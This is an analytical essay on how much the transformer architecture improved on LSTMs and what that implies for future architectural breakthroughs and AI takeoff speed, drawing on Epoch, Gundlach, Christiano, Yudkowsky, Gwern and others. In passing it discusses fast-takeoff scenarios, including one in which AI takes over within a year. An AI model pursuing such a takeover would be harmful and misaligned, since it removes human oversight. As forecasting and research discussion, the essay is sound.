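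The Epoch group's method can't show whether the transformer changed the slope of the trend, because its main model gives LSTMs and transformers the same scaling exponents. The group also tested three versions with other forms of scaling, including exponents that changed over time. These predicted unseen results nearly as well, explaining 88% to 91% of the variation, compared with 91% for the main model. Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments allowed the exponents to differ, describe progress as coming more in bursts than a smooth trend suggests. At 2023 compute levels, they attribute 72% of the total gain in efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to transformers, while the Epoch group's estimate implies 23%.

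In a 2025 online discussion, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures AI capabilities, read the Epoch graph as showing essentially no jump when transformers arrived. He extended the line through the best LSTMs up to 2016 and saw the slope change by less than a factor of two. He added that even this change might be an artefact, because the measurement method changed at about the same point. That is a serious possibility, since the graph combines several benchmarks and WikiText dates only from 2016, so the earlier results come mostly from Penn Treebank. Kwa's upper limit is rough because he read it off the graph without fitting a separate model.

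### Selection bias in fitted trends

Any estimate based on published models may also confuse the effect of better methods with the effect of larger training runs. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the Epoch model assumes every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. In reality some have better methods than others, and they know this from small experiments when they decide how much data and compute to use, but the analyst sees only the size of the resulting run.

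The bias can be in either direction. If laboratories with better methods also train on more data, the fit attributes too much of the improvement to data and underestimates progress in methods. If better methods let a laboratory lead without scaling up as far, the fit overestimates that progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with the dates and data set sizes of the Epoch models, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the bias depends on how much hidden quality varies, which nobody has measured.

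Whitfill suspects that the Epoch fit overestimates the rate of progress from better use of data. That rate is $\beta_y/\beta$, so an estimate of the exponent $\beta$ that is too small makes the rate too large. Controlled experiments give a $\beta$ of about 0.37, but the Epoch fit gives about 0.04. If $\beta_y$ is correct and only $\beta$ is wrong, the fit overstates the rate about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first pass and notes that the two values of $\beta$ could differ for many other reasons.

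One such reason is that the Epoch group mostly left out the irreducible loss, while the experiments included it. If the part of the loss that depends on data were a tenth of the total, an exponent of 0.37 for that part would look like 0.037 for the whole. The same omission would shrink $\beta_y$ in proportion, leaving the ratio unchanged. This fits the group's finding that adding an irreducible loss made little difference to the estimated pace. The ninefold figure therefore probably overestimates selection bias, although the bias could still be large.

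Whitfill's calculation is about the yearly rate, but the estimate of the transformer's 9.6-fold gain has a similar weakness. Laboratories that adopted transformers early may also have had better data, more careful tuning or larger budgets. If the fit does not fully account for these, the estimated gain from the architecture includes their effect.

### Faster growth in compute

The Epoch group cites estimates that training compute doubled about every six months over the deep-learning era, with a sharp rise around 2018 and 2019, when transformers became standard in language modelling. The group estimated that larger models accounted for about 83% of the improvement from a 2016 LSTM to a 2018 transformer, and better methods for 18%. It calculated these shares by averaging each factor's contribution over the different orders in which the factors could be added, and described the shares as illustrative.

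Suppose reducible loss follows $C^{-a}$ and the largest budget grows by a factor of $g$ each year. The logarithm of reducible loss then falls by

$$a \cdot \ln g \quad \text{per year}$$

A plot of the best results against time shows only the product of the scaling exponent and the growth rate of compute. With Gundlach and colleagues' exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer, switching to the transformer would make the line 33% steeper if compute budgets kept growing 4.1-fold a year. An unchanged LSTM would produce the same bend if budgets began growing 6.5-fold a year. Kwa's limit of a factor of two allows either explanation or a combination of the two. A short surge in compute could also look like a jump, since the loss would fall quickly and then the old slope would resume.

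The possible causes differ more clearly in other comparisons:

| Cause | Best loss over time | Transformer's compute saving over the LSTM | LSTMs trained with the larger budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower curve, same exponent | One-time drop | Same at every budget | No drop |
| Larger exponent | Lasting bend | Grows with the budget | No bend |
| Faster growth in compute only | Bend while the faster growth lasts | None | Same bend |

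Published models help little with the last column, because few laboratories trained very large LSTMs after 2018. When the Epoch group fitted its model to non-transformers alone, the results were too uncertain to show even the direction of progress. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or methods at random. Failing that, analysts could study an event that changed a laboratory's compute but not the quality of its methods, such as a lottery for computing time. Training both designs with the same amounts of compute also avoids the problem, and the two experiments that did so suggest a larger exponent, though only at small scale.

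Even perfect data on compute would not show how much of its growth the transformer caused. In Kwa's explanation, budgets had begun to grow just before the transformer appeared, the transformer made better use of them, and this encouraged further investment. The Epoch group likewise warns that its estimate could be too low if the transformer made larger budgets worthwhile, because part of the growth in compute would then be an effect of the architecture. The transformer can't have been the only reason for that growth, since OpenAI also spent ten months training an LSTM to play Dota 2.

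## What the switch is said to show about future architectures

People who argue about the switch mostly want to predict the next one. If a single idea can multiply what existing compute achieves, a small group could pull far ahead with little warning. If the gains from such ideas shrink as a field grows, progress will mostly follow spending, and other groups will have time to respond. People have cited the transformer as evidence for both views, sometimes with unreliable figures.

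### How large the next win will be

In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff, the period in which AI goes from a useful technology to one that transforms the world. Christiano expected it to be gradual. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. He gave a faster takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

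Christiano's case rests partly on how research fields mature. Once a problem becomes valuable, many people work on it and find the large, easy gains, so a later idea that takes little work to find should add little. He said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than quadrupling spending on compute, and that over time even smaller jumps would surprise him. He counted both the transformer and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, as big wins by small groups. But he thought the transformer was a much smaller win than AlexNet, and that later wins would be smaller still.

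Christiano read the transformer paper as showing a 10- to 100-fold saving in compute and conceded that this counted against his view. He conceded more than he had to, because the transformer used only five to six times less compute than the best single recurrent translation model, and Google's updated LSTM eliminated that saving in 2018. But even a fivefold saving is above his threshold, and the gain in language modelling was probably larger.

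Yudkowsky thought that many more ideas like the transformer remained to be found, and he expected them to bring gains of similar size. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four. He also expected old methods to saturate, so that further training would stop helping until someone found a new technique. He guessed that the best recurrent methods, scaled up to the size of GPT-1, would have failed or levelled off.

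LSTMs of about GPT-1's size did work, though. ELMo set records in early 2018, and when OpenAI tried a smaller LSTM in GPT-1's procedure, it did worse than the transformer but did not fail. Christiano had another explanation for poor scaling, which was that any method developed at one scale works badly at much larger scales unless people keep adjusting it. Few people kept adjusting large LSTMs after 2018, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

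Yudkowsky also suggested that a major advance might look only slightly better at first, then become four or ten times as efficient after a couple of years of other people's improvements. In scaling experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found partial support for this. The transformer's advantage grows, but mostly because compute grows, and later refinements hardly changed its scaling exponent.

Any bet on a "tenfold win" would need to define the term, as both men noticed. It could mean that the new method reaches the old method's result with a tenth of the compute, or that the old method needs ten times the compute to reach the new method's result. These two compute ratios differ when the scaling exponents differ, and for LSTMs and transformers at 2023 budgets the second is several times the first.

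Changes to the basic design since then have been small, as Christiano predicted. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have raised efficiency less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year. His estimate excludes the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from that correction at 3.7-fold for 2023 compute budgets, just under Christiano's threshold. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, and he raised his estimate from an initial three- to fivefold after readers pointed out techniques he had missed. One reader listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimiser that the reader said doubled efficiency.

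Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a possible exception. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, well above a factor of four, although each answer costs much more to produce. But the gain came from a change in how developers train and run models, not from a new architecture, and well-funded laboratories did much of the work, so it may not be the kind of cheap insight that Christiano meant.

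Carl Shulman, who took Christiano's side, argued that with thousands of people contributing, no single idea should matter much. He thought it would take a separate coincidence for one algorithm to produce a massive leap just as AI began to speed up its own development. The history of language models looks more dependent on single ideas than his argument implies, since Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gain by 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs. However, their estimate depends on extrapolating from a small, old LSTM to 2023 compute budgets.

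### Whether language models would have stalled without transformers

Gwern Branwen, a writer known for his essays on scaling, objected when Christiano dismissed the transformer as too small an example. Gwern argued that LSTMs scaled poorly and struggled beyond about 100 million parameters. He thought that without transformers, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3, seen little benefit, and left the field with small recurrent networks. The longer the transformer went undiscovered, he argued, the more compute its eventual inventors would have had to exploit.

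Gwern said that LSTMs above 100 million parameters were almost unknown, which isn't quite right. RNMT+ and Google's 2016 language model were both well above that size. His claim about the slope has better support. He cited Kaplan and colleagues, as well as Droppo and Elibol's speech experiments, and made a rough calculation from the speech exponents. GPT-3 used about 36,400 times as much compute as those experiments. If the two designs start level and compute grows by that factor, the transformer's advantage becomes

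$$36{,}400^{\,(0.197/0.167)\,-\,1} \approx 6.6$$

Gwern got 6.4, and considered it a lower bound because the speech models were already close to their irreducible loss.

The text experiments can be used to roughly check the guess about a recurrent GPT-3. GPT-3 used about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. On the fitted curves, an LSTM trained with that much compute would match a 2017-style transformer trained with about $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. Byrnes cites a description of GPT-2's training as a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, which is about $10^{21}$ FLOPs if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. A recurrent GPT-3 would therefore have been slightly worse than GPT-2, and Gwern had wondered whether it would do even that well. The agreement may be luck, since the calculation extends the LSTM's curve more than a millionfold beyond its largest run. The calculation also can't show whether LSTMs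 would have stalled, because it assumes a power law, which never levels off above its irreducible loss.

Gwern thought people could see what would have happened without transformers, since no great recurrent networks appeared after 2017. Christiano replied that the outcome depends on what researchers would have tried instead. They had largely stopped working on recurrent language models because they had transformers, so the lack of progress proves little. Redesigned recurrent networks reached 7 billion parameters in 2024 and 2025, once researchers returned to the problem.

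Christiano also asked which alternative history Gwern had in mind. LSTMs with attention were already popular by 2017, so a lasting stall would have required either that nobody invented attention in 2014 or that everyone used it without trying self-attention. Neither is very plausible, because researchers had published self-attention by 2016, and Facebook had a competitive translator without recurrence a month before the transformer paper. A delay of a year or two is more plausible.

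Forethought argues that rising budgets would have made the transformer hard to miss. It suggests that even a badly built transformer in 2026 might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, rather than the 1,000 times of a well-built one, and that somebody would notice. The figures are illustrative, but the argument holds for any design whose advantage grows with compute.

The unused compute would also have built up more slowly than Gwern's argument suggests. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's efficiency gain at 77-fold for 2017 compute budgets and 352-fold for 2023 budgets. With budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, those gains equal 3.1 and 4.2 years of growth. Finding the transformer in 2023 instead of 2017 would therefore have enlarged the jump by only about one year of budget growth.

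Earlier in the exchange, Christiano had said that a hard (very sudden) takeoff would require developers to be using methods that fail at a budget of, say, $10^{25}$ FLOPs while doing research with $10^{30}$, and that the new method would have to be more than ten times as efficient. The 2017 switch did not look like that, because LSTM translators were still competitive at the largest budgets then in use, and the transformer pulled far ahead only as budgets grew. Christiano accepted that compute had been growing quickly from a tiny base, but expected most of the possible growth to be over before AI became transformative.

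### Breaks in lineage and breaks in performance

Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025) predicts that no known way of improving AI will lead to AGI. In its scenario, someone finds a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and AI takes over within a year. In the discussion below the essay, Ruthenis argued that the best technology of one period seldom develops from the best of the previous one. Cars, for example, replaced horses but were not developed from them. He expected AGI to come from a neglected line of research, and gave the move from fully connected networks to transformers as an example of such a break.

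Kwa separated two questions that Ruthenis had treated as one. He agreed that the leading technology is often replaced by one that did not develop from it. But he thought it was rare for performance to then jump, or improve much faster than before, in a field that is already well funded. Of the examples they discussed, he considered only rockets a real discontinuity.

He then compared the essay's scenario with the arrival of the transformer. If little happens for eight years and a new architecture then brings all the remaining progress in one year, the rate of improvement has to rise about eightfold, whereas Kwa had estimated that it changed less than twofold around 2017. He thought it more likely that a somewhat different design would appear in 2027, overtake the transformer in 2029, and speed up progress by a factor of 1.5 to 2. He gave even odds that another big architectural innovation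 would change the rate of progress without causing a jump, and thought that any jump might be small.

Ruthenis suggested why a break in lineage might not show up as a jump in performance. A new approach often looks promising in theory but starts out much worse than the existing one. People improve the prototypes for years, and the market adopts the new technology as soon as it is slightly better than the old one. Buyers then see performance improve smoothly, even though they have changed technology.

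Neural translation fits this account well, and another commenter thought it was the best recent example of a completely different method taking over. At the end of 2014, neural and phrase-based systems were about level on English-to-German, with the best neural ensemble less than one BLEU point ahead of that year's phrase-based winner. Neural systems kept improving, and within two years Google had replaced its phrase-based system with a neural one.

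The transformer fits less well, because it wasn't a complete break from its predecessors. Christiano described its history as taking the LSTM out of the LSTM with attention, and the parts it inherited from Google's LSTM translator support that description. Its first published results beat the best machine translation systems on German, so it also didn't spend years as a poor prototype. Attention had matured inside the recurrent systems it later replaced. Anyone using this precedent to look for the transformer's successor should therefore examine components of current models at least as closely as rival architectures. Several recent recurrent designs already work best when combined with attention.

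Ruthenis was not persuaded that any of this bears on AGI. He preferred reasoning about how AI works to comparing it with other technologies, and said that how smoothly designs change is a separate question from how smoothly capabilities change. That is a fair reply to an argument based on cars and refrigerators, but it also weakens his own use of the transformer, which is a historical comparison too.

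### Ideas whose advantage appears only at scale

If a new design has a better scaling exponent, a small test may understate its value. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some designs may even do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, so researchers with little compute would reject them. A limit on compute would then slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use.

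The transformer's advantage was easy to see in translation, where its base model beat every earlier system on German after half a day of training. The advantage was less clear in language modelling, where Transformer-XL barely beat a well-tuned LSTM on the small Penn Treebank dataset. A group that tested the design only on that dataset might have decided it wasn't worth pursuing.

Chinchilla scaling is a better example of an advantage that stayed hidden. It corrected a mistake that lasted from 2020 to 2022. Byrnes gives two likely reasons it lasted that long: the correction made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it took a series of expensive runs.

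Researchers disagree about how much compute large algorithmic advances take to develop. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a group at the University of Chicago, concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A commenter replied that the three largest advances in the study all began at tiny scale, although later experiments shaped the versions in use today. The commenter is right about the transformer's development, since the big transformer model took about a twentieth of the GPU time that Google's LSTM translator had needed for French. But researchers needed far more compute to learn how much better the transformer was.

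Large developers gain more from a design of this kind. Forethought, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' work, estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose compute budgets kept growing, but only 155-fold for one that stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOPs. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, so a developer with a fixed compute budget would have seen little progress after the switch.

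Forethought concludes from this that a policy of letting training runs grow while trying to hold back better algorithms will probably fail, because growing budgets make such algorithms easier to notice and more valuable. It also concludes that a limit on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than people had assumed. Both conclusions depend on future improvements behaving like the switch from LSTMs, and Forethought doesn't assume that they will. Larger budgets may open up kinds of improvement that nobody can test today, in which case progress could be faster or slower than past rates suggest.

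Byrnes instead uses the same history to argue for a sudden takeoff. He reasons that if researchers gained less than tenfold from improving the transformer after they found it, they must have come close to the design's limit fairly quickly. Christiano, who expects gradual progress, had made a similar claim in 2018, when he guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could nearly match the machine learning of 2017 within three years, given modern computers and data. Byrnes expects a completely new kind of AI to replace language models, and thinks researchers would improve it to near its limit just as fast.

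For that argument, Byrnes also assumes that the new AI would need little compute and would not get its abilities from training data. The transformer supports neither assumption. It needed more and more compute and training data to reach its current abilities, and Byrnes credits much recent progress to better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a likelier explanation than designs that improve with scale. The next large gain might therefore come without much change to the architecture.

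### Conditions in 2017 and in 2026

The transformer overtook LSTMs when the field was small and budgets were low, and both have since grown. A leapfrog here means a rival architecture overtaking the transformer before those who have invested in transformers can adapt.

| Condition | 2017 | Late 2026 | Leapfrog now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | about $10^{19}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOPs in translation | about $10^{26}$ FLOPs | likelier |
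| Number of researchers | small groups could lead a field | many more people, mostly working on transformers | less likely |
| Cost of a full-scale trial | 28 GPU-days for the big transformer | about $200 million | less likely |
| Published code | leaders released designs and code | some leaders publish little | likelier |
| Hardware and software | already suited to the transformer's main operation | tuned for transformers over several years | less likely |

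Higher spending makes a better exponent more valuable. Forethought mentions a proposal that puts today's training runs at $10^{26}$ FLOPs, over four million times the compute of the big transformer. If a new design's exponent beat the transformer's by as much as the modern transformer's beat the LSTM's, its advantage would be about 70 times larger at today's budgets than at those of 2017. But large budgets also let established developers retrain quickly once they know about the new design, so the larger advantage mainly helps a group that can keep its discovery private. Outspending everyone is also harder now. Christiano pointed out that spending 100 times more is easy when it means $1 million and nearly impossible when it means $10 billion.

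Christiano argues that with more researchers, there should be fewer large, easy ideas left to find. Yudkowsky doubted that people are paid to look for such ideas when safer work has predictable results. That doubt is reasonable, because a field can grow quickly while the number of people working on alternatives to attention hardly changes. A larger field is still less likely to have missed something easy, so its growth lowers the chance of a leapfrog, though by less than one would expect from the headcount alone.

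Anyone can now repeat the 2017 transformer experiment for less than $100, but only a few companies can show that a design beats the best current models. Byrnes describes nanochat, an open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The run costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its peak, the run uses $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, more than was used to train the original big transformer. At the same price and speed, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOPs would cost about $210 million.

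A group with a good idea can avoid part of this cost by training models at several small sizes and extrapolating. Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM and the transformer this way, but a modest error in their exponents could shift the total gain roughly tenfold in either direction. Spending $200 million on the basis of such an extrapolation would be risky, so new designs are more likely to enter large models one layer at a time.

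Secrecy makes it easier for a developer to leapfrog its rivals. Google published the transformer in June 2017 and released the code that month, so most translation teams had caught up by the next year's competition. A commenter on Byrnes's essay named DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, all Chinese, as the most advanced models with published methods. If a developer that doesn't publish found a better architecture today, its rivals might see only that its models had improved. But secrecy also gives outsiders less to build on, which makes such a discovery a little less likely.

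Hardware gave the transformer an advantage, but it is now an obstacle for new designs. The transformer relied on matrix multiplication, for which fast code already existed. Since then, engineers have written special software for attention, such as FlashAttention, which sped up some training setups threefold, and Byrnes presumes that newer GPUs also suit transformers better. He guesses that a hurried first version of a training setup can be about 20 times slower than a well-optimised one. A commenter thought this figure was far too high, citing large training runs since 2019 that used between 30% and 55% of their chips' peak speed, a spread of less than twofold. But those were all well-tuned transformers from major developers. A new kind of network would start without that work, so a design that needs a third as many FLOPs might still take longer to train at first.

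Together, these changes make it less likely than in 2017 that a small outside group will overtake the leading developers with a new architecture. A large developer that found one privately would have a better chance of pulling ahead, and would gain more from it.

Another way to estimate the chances ignores all these conditions. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for $T$ years will probably last about $T$ more. The probability that it ends within the next $t$ years is

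$$P = \frac{t}{T+t}$$

The transformer is nine years old, and an estimate based only on its age gives a 25% chance of an equally important new paradigm within three years and a 50% chance within nine. This method is useful when nothing else is known, but here it leaves out the growth in spending and in the number of researchers since 2017. It also treats the arrival of a new paradigm as a single date, but even the transformer took about three years to replace the LSTM.

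### Who led before and after

The same companies led translation before and after the switch. Before June 2017, Google had the best single English-to-German model and Facebook had the best ensemble. Google's transformer then beat both. Google's updated LSTM narrowly beat the transformer in April 2018, and Facebook took the record two months later with a better-trained transformer. Google had the most invested in LSTM translation and also invented the transformer, so the switch was not a case of a newcomer overtaking the leaders.

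Leadership changed more in language models. ELMo, the leading model that other researchers built on in early 2018, came from a non-profit institute and a university. Within a year, the most prominent models were OpenAI's GPT series and Google's BERT, and by 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 was the largest. OpenAI gained more from the transformer in this area than Google did, although Google had invented it and had the authors, the code and plenty of its own chips. OpenAI's decision to keep scaling a model that predicts the next token explains this difference better than the architecture, which both companies had.

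No leading developer is known to have dropped attention. Byrnes quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing in 2025 that all of today's models use the basic transformer, and Astral Codex Ten still treated the transformer in 2026 as the most recent paradigm of its kind. Some developers keep their designs secret, so one could have dropped attention without announcing it.
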